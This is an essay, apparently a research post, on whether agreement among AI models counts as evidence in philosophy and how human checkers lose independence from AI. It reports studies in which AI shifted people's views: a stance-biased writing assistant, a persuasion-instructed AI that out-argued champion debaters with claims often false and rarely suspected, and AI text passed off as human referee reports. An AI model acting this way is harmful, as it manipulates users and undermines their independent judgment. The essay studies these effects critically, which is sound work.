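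A contradiction between claims about geography is a sign that at least one of them is false. If pluralists are right, moral claims often conflict without any of them being false, so a model can't rely on such conflicts to find its mistakes. Queloz warns that filtering moral claims for consistency can distort a model's picture of ethics. If several developers filtered claims this way, their models might converge on the same tidy theory because training had removed the same conflicts. Queloz also thinks that some choices depend on what matters most to the person making them. If so, we would expect reasonable people to choose differently, and unanimity among models on such a choice would suggest a shared preference rather than a discovery.

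Queloz's conclusion depends on values conflicting irreducibly, which utilitarians and Kantians deny. His argument is mainly about values, so it leaves open whether truths in logic or metaphysics fit together well enough for models to correct themselves. Even where truths do fit together, the detective needs a fact that the dishonest witnesses didn't supply. If everyone who taught a model about intuitions used the ratio of 20, the model's training text might contain nothing that conflicts with it.

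### Three cases

One could argue that if models track the truth, they converge, that they do converge, and that they therefore track the truth. As a deductive argument, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. (Bentham's Bulldog avoids it by treating convergence as evidence rather than proof.) Five models might well all call the argument valid, since people often argue this way. But a user can refute them with a counterexample. If the models had all copied the same false answer, both premises could still be true and the conclusion would be false. This shows that the argument is invalid however many models call it valid, so the user doesn't need to rely on their agreement.

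Most people, and current models according to Bentham's Bulldog, agree that pointless intense pain is bad. The models' agreement adds almost no evidence, because their training text is close to unanimous and they would have agreed whether or not the judgment was true. Models trained only on ancient Greek and Roman writing would probably have agreed that slavery is permissible. This is no reason to doubt that pain is bad, because people know pain from their own experience. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an AI without feelings couldn't see what is bad about pain. Such a model's agreement would be evidence of what people say about pain, which we already know.

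Newcomb's problem is less clear because people disagree about it. The more capable models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested leaned towards taking only the closed box, so they weren't just repeating philosophers' most common answer, which is to take both. Perhaps greater ability helped them find the right answer. But they may instead have learned from online communities where taking one box is popular, or from training that rewards whatever goes with a high average score. Either of these influences would have led them to converge on one box even if taking both were rational.

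Agreement on Newcomb's problem could therefore be better evidence than agreement about pain, if researchers could rule out these other explanations. They would learn most from models that were trained without that text or those rewards, initially favoured taking both boxes, and changed their answer as they became more capable.

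## Can people who use AI serve as an independent check?

Models from different developers may have learned the same standards for judging arguments, so a human philosopher seems like a natural outside check. She may share some of those standards, since people with her education wrote part of the training text and rated some of the answers. But she didn't learn to judge arguments from the models, so she may have doubts about the ratio of 20 that no model raises. If she regularly works with a model, however, its answers also influence what she thinks, and her agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is right.

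Suppose she consults a model about the pig argument. In the simplest case, the model rejects the argument and she adopts its verdict. She could instead reach her own verdict from considerations that the model selected. Its list might include the benefit to patients and the strength of the contrary intuition, but leave out that people who have always benefited from animal experiments would probably have that intuition anyway. She could then reason well from the list and still reach the wrong verdict. Finally, after months of reading such analyses, she might come to share the model's standard that any argument with a surprising conclusion must contain a mistake.

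Absorbing a standard matters most for shared method errors. A philosopher can reconsider a borrowed verdict or read beyond a poor list, but once she has absorbed the ratio of 20, she will apply it even to arguments she has never shown to a model. Researchers have also studied this effect the least, because most experiments measure what people think about a topic and few measure how they judge arguments.

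### What deference costs

Suppose a reviewer working unaided would catch 80 of an AI's 100 errors. If she adopts the AI's verdict half the time, she examines only 50 of the errors and catches 80 per cent of those, or 40.

errors caught = unaided rate × (1 − share of wrong verdicts adopted)

The number of errors the reviewer catches depends only on how she handles the AI's wrong verdicts. If she accepted most of its correct answers without checking but adopted only one wrong verdict in ten, she would still catch 72 errors. A reviewer can therefore rely heavily on AI and still check well, provided she can tell when to stop relying on it.

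Deference also makes her approval less informative. Suppose the AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and she approves all 80. Working unaided, she also approves 4 of the 20 wrong answers, so 95 per cent of the answers she approves are right. If she defers to the AI half the time, she approves 12 of the wrong answers, and the figure falls to 87 per cent.

An absorbed standard causes a different kind of harm. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are slips and 20 are method errors, and that, working unaided, she would catch 90 per cent of the slips and 40 per cent of the method errors.

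| Reviewer | Slips caught, of 80 | Method errors caught, of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works unaided | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Adopts the AI's verdict half the time | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Never defers, but has absorbed the AI's standards | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The last reviewer works hard and often disagrees with the AI, but she misses every error of the kind that a second model would also miss. An auditor who looked only at the totals would still consider her almost as good as the first reviewer.

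### Drafts and moral advice

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It suggested sentences that each raised a consideration, but never told anyone what to conclude. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reports that these people tended to follow the assistant's stance in their posts, and that their own opinions had also shifted when they were surveyed afterwards.

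Sebastian Krügel and colleagues tested plain advice in the same year. They showed 767 Americans a trolley dilemma along with an answer from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About four in five said they would have judged the same way without it, so many of them underestimated its influence. A reviewer's sincere report that she made up her own mind is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't influence her.

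Both experiments used models that are now very old, and both measured opinions within the same session.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the most thorough recent test. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade them. Participants weren't told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

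The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

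Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down to write about 55 words after a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

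The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when a persuader was misleading them. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's suspicion that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. People could at least have looked up those claims. When a model gives a philosopher fifteen considerations against the pig argument, she can't look up how much each one should count, and the number of considerations may be enough to impress her.

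But the debaters were competing with the AI, and the people it persuaded were paid online volunteers. The researchers had also instructed it to persuade them. The experiment doesn't show that an AI would persuade an expert in her own field, or that an AI which is only trying to help would have as much influence. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is only weak evidence that knowledge protects people from persuasion, because it measures the AI's lead and not how far the views of better-informed people moved.

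Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. If people defer mainly when the advice is good, a reviewer loses less than the even split in the worked example suggests. In philosophy, though, she would have to recognise good advice by her own standards.

### Minutes and months

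In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments re-rated their views five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people had chosen how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. An AI had increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers had increased it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

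So a single conversation has little lasting effect. For cross-checking, however, the immediate effect can matter more. A referee who reads a model's analysis and writes her report the same day judges the paper while the influence is strongest. Even if she would have thought differently months later, that doesn't help the paper's author. This is one reason to have people record their judgments before they see any AI output.

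The follow-up also can't show what happens to someone who consults a model every working day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. An opinion about one policy may fade because nothing reinforces it, but a daily user would keep meeting the same way of arguing on every subject.

One of their results comes close to measuring a change in how people argue. After eight hours of coaching with the AI, the debaters wrote more like it. Their messages were 19 per cent longer, and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. But they were deliberately copying an opponent that had beaten them, with money at stake, and their opinion of such arguments may not have improved.

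### Does AI change what people count as good reasoning?

Sourati and colleagues worry that AI will gradually redefine what people regard as credible speech or good reasoning, by making some ways of framing a problem more prominent than others. Their opinion piece reviews research from several fields and covers diversity in language, perspective and reasoning.

The evidence is strongest for language. When people have AI polish their Reddit posts, academic abstracts or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to predict the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. In experiments on creative tasks, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, and less experienced writers benefited especially. But different people's ideas were also more similar. Other research found that users often accept a suggested continuation because it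 seems good enough, rather than writing their own.

For reasoning, the case is mostly indirect. Models do well on many tasks when they reason in explicit, linear steps, and developers reward them for it. Sourati and colleagues suggest that this could discourage more abstract or intuitive styles, which are harder to model. In an example they give, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule while a few broke it. It took four times as long to learn the right labels when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.

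A philosopher who spent years reading tidy, explicit arguments might likewise come to trust a neat principle over an awkward case, or to mark down an essay that makes its point through one strange example. Or she might just become clearer. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardisation is useful, for instance because it helps people coordinate. They also say that nobody has yet followed users over a long period to see whether their reasoning strategies change. Such a change is the effect that matters most for shared method errors, and it remains a reasonable hypothesis, supported by short experiments on writing style and ideas.

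### A loop between people and models

People also influence models, because developers train later models on what people write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could eventually lock a whole population into a false belief. A model learns people's opinions and repeats them. People mistake the model for an independent source and become more confident, and the next model learns from their increased confidence.

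Their mathematical version has one AI and many users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a fresh measurement, which is imprecise but not biased. The AI combines the users' current beliefs and reports the result, and the users combine that report with their own measurements. The users don't realise that the report already contains their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The group locks in to a false belief if

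number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1

where a trust of 0 means ignoring the other side and 1 means treating its belief as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1, so anything higher on both sides is enough.

The product is the factor by which an old opinion's weight changes each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. If the product is below 1, that weight shrinks and new measurements correct the early mistakes. If it is above 1, the weight grows faster than new evidence comes in, and in the model the group then has no chance of settling on the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that a very large population doesn't automatically push the product above 1, because people give less weight to each person's opinion in a larger group. Fact-checking counteracts the feedback loop, as do abilities that an AI acquires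 without learning from people.

The users in this model at least get a steady supply of unbiased measurements. The closest thing philosophers have is a fresh intuition about a new case, and if using AI changes how people respond to cases, those intuitions become part of the feedback loop too.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 simulated people varied opinions on each of four topics from the Reddit forum "Change My View", such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an AI authority read all the opinions and shared a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much they trusted the authority. On all four topics, the opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. In one run, the average moved from about the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1.

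This shows that the loop can work through words as well as numbers, but one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played all the people and the authority. The experiments on debate showed that copies of one model tend to converge anyway. Real users also talk to each other, read books and sometimes dislike being told what to think.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if people learn from the model and the model learns from people, diversity should start to fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could study.

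Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individual users, estimated diversity was lower after an update in all six versions of the analysis, but the drop was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not how they reason about them. A group could discuss fewer topics while arguing about them in as many ways as before, or discuss a wide range of topics and judge them all by the ratio of 20.

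### Philosophers who work with AI

The number of philosophers who use AI in their research seems to be unknown, but the practice has become one of the profession's main quarrels. In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written, with Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong as the listed author. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts.

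Goldstein therefore didn't take his verdict from the AI, though some of the considerations supporting it came from Claude. It is harder to say whether his standards were independent of Claude's, because he alone decided what counted as an error to correct.

Later that month the journal prohibited AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. Lazar, an associate editor, shared the new policy, which says that journals exist to identify talented researchers as well as to spread knowledge, and that there are plenty of other ways to do the latter. Other journals' rules vary. *Ethics* asks authors to disclose which AI tools they used and how, as a reader quotes it in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that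 AI contributed nothing to a paper's content, style or citations.

In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom argues that if a tool makes a paper better, refusing to use it is bad scholarship, like choosing the second-best statistical test. By "better" he means that experts who compared the two versions blind would prefer the one written with AI. This is a fair test of most improvements, but it would fail to detect an error of method if the experts had absorbed their standards from the same models, because they would then prefer the AI-assisted version for its faults as well as its merits.

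A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks in Delo's *Strokovna revija* why a journal should reject an AI-written article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the required standard. The answer depends partly on how the human reviewers reached their view. *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (Daily Nous, 2026) cites a study that found AI had written 7 to 17 per cent of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers, and describes a suspected case in philosophy. If the human referee has pasted in a model's report, the editor has two AI reviews but thinks a person wrote one of them.

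Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that when an expert writes a paper, her decision to develop the idea is evidence that it deserves attention, and that the same words from a model would provide less evidence. One can accept this without thinking the AI's arguments are worse.

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the retired philosopher Dan Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy is about accumulating truths, no matter where they come from. He thinks it is closer to literature and expresses the outlook and voice of the person who wrote it. He also objects that philosophers with dozens of colleagues down the corridor now prefer to work alone with Claude or ChatGPT. This habit could make their judgments less independent, because two colleagues who would have argued with each other may each consult the same model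 instead, and then agree.

The discussion under Kaufman's post illustrates how hard this is to notice. A reader ran a long pseudonymous comment through a detection program, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. The commenter replied that, even if this were true, it wouldn't make any sentence false or any inference invalid. That is correct, and such programs can be mistaken. But someone who wanted to know how many people had independently reached the commenter's view would still need to know who or what wrote the comment.

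### Objections nobody had thought of

Another reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, replied to Kaufman that even if philosophers never settle which theory is true, they do learn which arguments fail and why. Much of that work consists of trying many objections and many variants of a theory, which AI should be very good at. Jimenez-Cordero argues this without measuring it, but the claim fits the study of public debates, in which five models told to vary their essays produced most of the human writers' main arguments, more than most people would come up with alone.

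The considerations an AI selects can therefore make a person more or less independent of her starting point. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into believing them. Tools that search the literature could also make people more independent. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (Daily Nous, 2026) describes one that two philosophers built for their own field. A philosopher who used it might find a paper that neither she nor her colleagues knew, but if the whole profession used it, they might all overlook the same paper.

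Experienced readers seem to resist the surface appeal of AI writing. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss that makes them sound better, while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". To notice this, she must judge arguments by a different standard from the one the gloss satisfies. But this is one editor's impression, and she can't count the papers whose weak arguments she missed because of the gloss.

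In the pig example, a model might well mention that people's intuitions about animal experiments could be a product of habit, but give the point almost no weight. A philosopher who had never considered the point could read it in the model's list, give it much more weight, and arrive at a ratio closer to 2 than to the model's 20. But one who had absorbed the model's standard would agree that the point was worth mentioning and also give it little weight.

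## How could a shared error of method be found, and how could checkers be made more independent?

If a philosopher gives the intuition about pigs less weight than a model does, she can't show that the model is wrong without finding out how reliable such intuitions are. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998) that nobody can usefully do this. He grants that philosophers adjust theories to intuitions much as scientists adjust theories to observations, and he thinks this resemblance gives reflective equilibrium whatever authority it has. But scientists can also calibrate their instruments by checking the readings against things they already know.

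### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe sets out Cummins's argument and the main replies. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the proper response was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance and see how it distorted them.

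A similar check on intuitions would need an answer key that covers the same subject. The key couldn't come from the intuitions under test, or from any other source that needs calibrating, such as experts' intuitions. Nor could it consist only of cases on which everyone already agrees. Cummins thinks that only a fully developed theory of the subject, accepted for virtues such as simplicity, could meet these conditions. But a philosopher who had such a theory would no longer need her intuitions, because she could use the theory to answer her questions directly. Cummins therefore calls philosophical intuition "epistemologically useless".

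Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same standard. An ophthalmologist relies on her own eyesight to test a patient's. A colleague may have tested hers, but somebody further back relied on eyes that nobody had tested. Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, similarly doubts that such scepticism is more reasonable than scepticism about perception or memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition adds that sceptics seem to need intuitions about what justifies a belief to support their premises. It also concedes that defending intuition by appeal to intuition is circular, and that nobody should consult a crystal ball about whether crystal balls are reliable.

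These replies may show that people are entitled to rely on intuitions at all, but they don't show whether the right ratio for the pig argument is 2 or 20.

Brian Weatherson argues that people can check sight against touch but can't easily divide intuitions into kinds that check each other. Irikefe answers that touch needs calibrating too. That is true, but touch is still a useful check because it rarely fails in the same way as sight. Two models that learned to weigh intuitions from the same people are more likely to make the same mistakes, so each is a weaker check on the other.

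In a more practical reply, *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) points out that an answer key needn't cover the whole subject. Reliable answers for part of it are enough if an account of how the instrument works gives some reason to expect it to work on the rest. The paper calls this extrapolative calibration, and concludes that philosophers currently have no good way to do it for intuitions but might have one in future.

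Irikefe thinks they already have one for realistic cases. He argues that people judge a philosopher's invented example with their everyday abilities, so they should be fairly reliable about events that could easily happen. Suppose a man phones a hospital, hears that it has a patient with his wife's name, and concludes that she is in hospital. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. He has a true belief and a good reason for it, but when researchers presented this case in 23 countries, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of participants denied that he knew she was in hospital.

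This is good evidence that the intuition doesn't depend on culture or language, but people everywhere could have the same mistaken intuition. Experiments on pigs are also realistic, so the intuition about them would pass Irikefe's test even if it were a product of habit. He treats realism only as a rule of thumb that experiments can overrule, but the experiments he discusses test whether intuitions change with people's backgrounds or with the order and wording of the questions. They would not detect a bias that everyone shares.

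### Planting errors on purpose

Testing models as reviewers is easier, because researchers can make the answer key themselves. They would take sound arguments, introduce one fault into each, mix these with untouched arguments, and ask models from several developers to find the faults. The faults would include slips, such as an inverted fraction, and errors of method, such as rejecting a conclusion without saying which premise is false, or counting a repeated rumour as several independent reports. A model would get credit only for identifying the fault. Without the untouched arguments, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

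Here are invented results for two models and 200 flawed arguments:

| | Second model misses | Second model catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model misses | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| First model catches | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Each model misses 40 faults, or 20 per cent. If they missed faults independently, both would miss about 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 of the same ones, and chance alone would rarely raise that number above 13. In fact both miss 28. The second model catches only 12 of the first model's 40 misses, which is 30 per cent and not the 80 per cent that its overall record suggests. The correlation between their misses is

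(28/200 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 ÷ 0.16 = 0.625

or about 0.63, which makes the pair worth about 1.2 independent checkers.

Differences in difficulty could also explain the overlap, even without a shared standard. Suppose 50 of the faults are hard to spot, and each model misses 36 of these and only 4 of the other 150. Even if the models have nothing else in common, they will both miss about 50 × 0.72 × 0.72, or 26, of the hard ones, so difficulty would account for almost the whole overlap.

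Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same arguments to people who work without AI. If people easily find the faults that both models miss, the models probably share a blind spot. If people miss them too, the faults may be hard to find, or people may have the same blind spot. Researchers could also sort the 28 joint misses by type. If most were arguments that gave an intuition too much weight, researchers could plant the same fault in arguments about free will or personal identity and see whether both models miss it there too.

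The main limit of such a test is that its designers can plant only faults they recognise. Designers who used a ratio of 20 would never plant it as a mistake. They might take an argument that uses 20, change the ratio to 2, and mark down every model that failed to object. So if two models rarely miss the same planted faults, that is evidence that they don't share known kinds of error, but they could still share one that nobody has thought to plant.

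### Old mistakes and settled questions

Researchers could test whether models inherit the blind spots of their training text by using errors that philosophers once missed but have since recognised. They would train several models only on text written before philosophers recognised a particular error, then ask the models to assess arguments from that time.

One candidate is logical positivism, which Bentham's Bulldog gives as an example of a view that serious philosophers once held and that philosophers today plausibly know to be false. The positivists' best-known principle was that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if experience could in principle confirm it. A standard objection is that the principle itself seems to meet neither condition. Another candidate is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier made counterexamples like the hospital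 case famous in 1963, so a suitable model would be trained only on text from 1962 or earlier.

If several models missed the same objection, their failure would illustrate how current models may be sharing errors that nobody has noticed yet. If they found it, that would support the view that general ability lets a model correct the standards it was taught. Either result would be evidence on the main point on which optimists and pessimists about AI philosophy disagree.

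The test would be hard to run well. Much less old text exists, so the models would be weaker than current ones and might miss an objection for that reason alone. Testing them on planted slips of similar difficulty would help to show whether this was the cause. Modern introductions to old books could reveal the answer, and an idea can appear in print long before anyone sees its importance. In 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's article, Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. The developer would also have to avoid modern raters in post-training, or the models would learn modern standards from them. Today's philosophers decide which old views were mistakes, so the test can't include errors that they still make.

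Some conceptual questions have been answered in ways that don't depend on philosophers' approval. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight as soon as they could see. More than 300 years later, researchers tested children whose sight had been restored by surgery. At first the children couldn't recognise by sight objects they had felt, but they learned to within days. In logic, it seemed obvious that every condition defines a set of the things that satisfy it, until Russell showed that the condition "is not a member of itself" leads to a contradiction.

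Questions like these are the closest philosophers have to Galileo's objects of known size. Suppose researchers collected 60 of them, and the strong intuitive answer proved right on 40. If both answers had been equally likely beforehand, the intuition was about 2-to-1 evidence on these questions, and researchers could see that a model treating it as 20-to-1 evidence was giving it too much weight. They would have to choose the questions without looking at the answers, since the best-known examples are famous partly because intuition failed on them.

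Even a fair sample would be open to an objection that Galileo faced. He tested his telescope on towers and other objects on Earth, and opponents such as Martin Horky argued that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky. Likewise, intuitions about cubes and sets may be much more or much less reliable than intuitions about pigs.

### Choosing reasoning standards by their results

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using checkable questions to choose among reasoning standards. Bentham's Bulldog describes the proposal and considers it arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs on different epistemic constitutions, or deliberately chosen sets of reasoning standards. One might trust intuitions about cases while another trusted general principles, and they might differ in how they extended lessons from experience to questions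 that experience can't settle. The developers would then see which constitution did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the unverifiable questions to the AIs that used it.

This could remove the ratio of 20, which made the earlier forecaster 95 per cent confident in gut feelings that are right only 67 times in 100. A common way to score forecasters is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On such questions, a model with a ratio of 2 scores 0.22 and a model with a ratio of 20 scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. The developers would therefore select the ratio of 2.

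But this success may not transfer to philosophy. A constitution that used a ratio of 2 for forecasts and 20 for moral intuitions would get the same forecasting score as one that used 2 for both. Developers could prefer the uniform constitution because it is simpler, but how much simplicity should count is itself in dispute. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that good reasoning in checkable subjects may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require the right initial intuitions. If Queloz's pluralists are right that values don't form a tidy system, a constitution that scored best by favouring simple theories would make systematic mistakes in ethics.

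Bentham's Bulldog replies that if even this plan failed, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that an AI had found the right answers. The essay also suggests combining the views of the AIs with the best constitutions, so that one AI's quirks don't decide everything. This works only if those AIs still differ from one another. A contest that always rewarded the same standards would leave developers with several similar AIs, so they might do better to keep some that scored slightly lower but reasoned differently.

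Developers could test part of the assumption about transfer by holding back one checkable subject. For example, they might select constitutions using forecasting and physics, then see whether the constitutions rank the same on planted errors and on conceptual questions that have since been settled. If the ranking stayed the same, there would be more reason to expect it to hold for ethics, though it still might not. If the ranking changed, developers would have reason to doubt the plan before anyone relied on it.

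Training several leading models from scratch would be very expensive. Post-training several copies of one model would cost less, but the copies would all keep what the model learned in pretraining. The raters would also have to judge answers by each constitution instead of by their own standards, which they may not be able to do consistently.

### Different texts and traditions

A developer could also vary the pretraining text, using mostly analytic philosophy for one model and, say, classical Indian or Chinese texts and commentary for others. Those other models might then consider an objection that no one takes seriously in the first model's training text. However, much less text is available in some traditions, and using the same raters for every model could remove many of the differences.

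The best evidence that diversity between models is useful comes from research on a different problem, the effects of training models on AI-written text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled the new text, shuffled it, divided it again and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted a sample of real Wikipedia text.

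A single model with all the data did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started much worse, because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best, but with a larger model, groups of 16 did best. Groups kept their advantage when the researchers replaced a tenth of the AI-written text with fresh human text in each round. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it would have written, but another model's text can contain something it lacks.

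This supports keeping different models in use even when one currently performs best. But the models had only about 125 to 350 million parameters, the measure was word prediction, and nobody tested whether their reasoning errors became less correlated. All the shares of training data came from Wikipedia, so the models were trained on different articles but probably learned similar standards of argument. Sixteen models trained on different parts of the same philosophy library might likewise learn different examples but still give intuitions the same weight.

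Researchers would also have to check that apparent differences between traditions are real. Irikefe describes a long dispute about a thought experiment in which a man called Gödel is famous for a proof that he actually stole. Participants are asked whom people mean by "Gödel" if all they know about him is that he produced the proof. In 2004, 56.5 per cent of Western participants and 31.5 per cent of Chinese participants chose the thief, and later studies in East Asian languages seemed to confirm the gap. But in 2018 other researchers pointed out that some of the translations were ambiguous. When they removed the ambiguity from a Japanese version, the share choosing the thief rose from 30.6 to 50 per cent. A developer who compared a Chinese model with an American one could likewise mistake an effect of wording for evidence that the models reason independently.

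### Recording human judgments first

An easier measure is to have people write down their judgments before they see any AI output. A referee would record her verdict on a paper, her reasons for it and how much weight she gave each. Then she would read the model's analysis and write a second judgment, without altering the first.

A referee's second judgment, made after reading the AI's analysis, may well be better than her first, because the model can point out a slip or a paper she missed. But only the first can count as a separate opinion, since AI can influence a referee even when she thinks she has made up her own mind. With both judgments on record, an editor can see whether two referees agreed from the start or only after reading the same analysis. If some papers contained planted errors, the editor could also count how often the AI's analysis led referees to a fault they had missed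 and how often it led them to drop a correct objection.

This takes more of the referee's time, and it works only if she hasn't consulted a model beforehand or absorbed its standards months ago. Judgments from before these models existed can't have that problem. The PhilPapers Survey dates from late 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT, and journals may still hold referee reports from the same period. The survey gives only verdicts, but the reports also give reasons, so researchers could use them to see how philosophers weighed objections at the time and whether that changes. These older judgments still contain the errors that models learned from people.

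### Should a checker think like a human?

These proposals all rely on differences between checkers to make them independent, whereas Carlsmith wants AIs to do philosophy much as humans do. Most of the methods he suggests would bring models closer to good human practice. They include training on excellent examples of human philosophy, especially of people extending a concept to a new case in real life, and having the best human philosophers evaluate the results. If several developers followed this advice, their models could become better philosophers and also more alike.

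He argues that even if no way of extending a concept such as manipulation is objectively correct, people may care a great deal about extending it in their own way, without being able to describe it. He therefore thinks that teaching an AI philosophy may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics. A checker from outside the culture might have completely independent opinions about manipulation that no human would accept.

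In a comment on the essay, Dai objects that much of human philosophy, including its methods, must be wrong, because people disagree so much, even within analytic philosophy. Developers seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or reproduce the whole range of human traditions, errors included, and he finds neither acceptable. Another reader warns against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject it as a method. Carlsmith had said only that philosophers typically work this way. But if every developer trained models to use reflective equilibrium and Cummins's criticism were correct, all of their models would have learned to rely on uncalibrated data.

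Carlsmith's standard is what humans would endorse on reflection, which reduces the conflict. If people would give up the ratio of 20 once they understood where their intuition came from, a human-like AI in his sense would give it up too. Such an AI is hard to train, because developers have only the judgments of people who haven't yet done that reflecting. Carlsmith hopes that experiments on how models reflect, tools for inspecting their reasoning, and help from other AIs will let developers go beyond the best human evaluators. Dai thinks such methods have been underwhelming so far and face particular difficulties in philosophy.

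A very different reasoner would be less likely to share human errors, but people would find its reasoning harder to judge. Suppose a model trained on an unusual constitution gives the intuition about pigs no weight at all. The model might have detected something that humans overlook, or its training might have gone wrong. If it did well on planted errors and settled questions, a philosopher would have some reason to take it seriously, but she would still have only her own standards for evaluating its verdict on pigs.

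Such a model is more useful to her if she asks it for objections instead of verdicts. Suppose it points out that people who benefit from animal experiments would find them acceptable whether or not they were wrong. She can check that claim without trusting the model, and recognising a good objection is usually easier than thinking of one. She would still reject any objection whose force she couldn't see, including some good ones. But she could record the objections she rejects and return to them later, as the positivists' successors did with objections to the principle of meaning.
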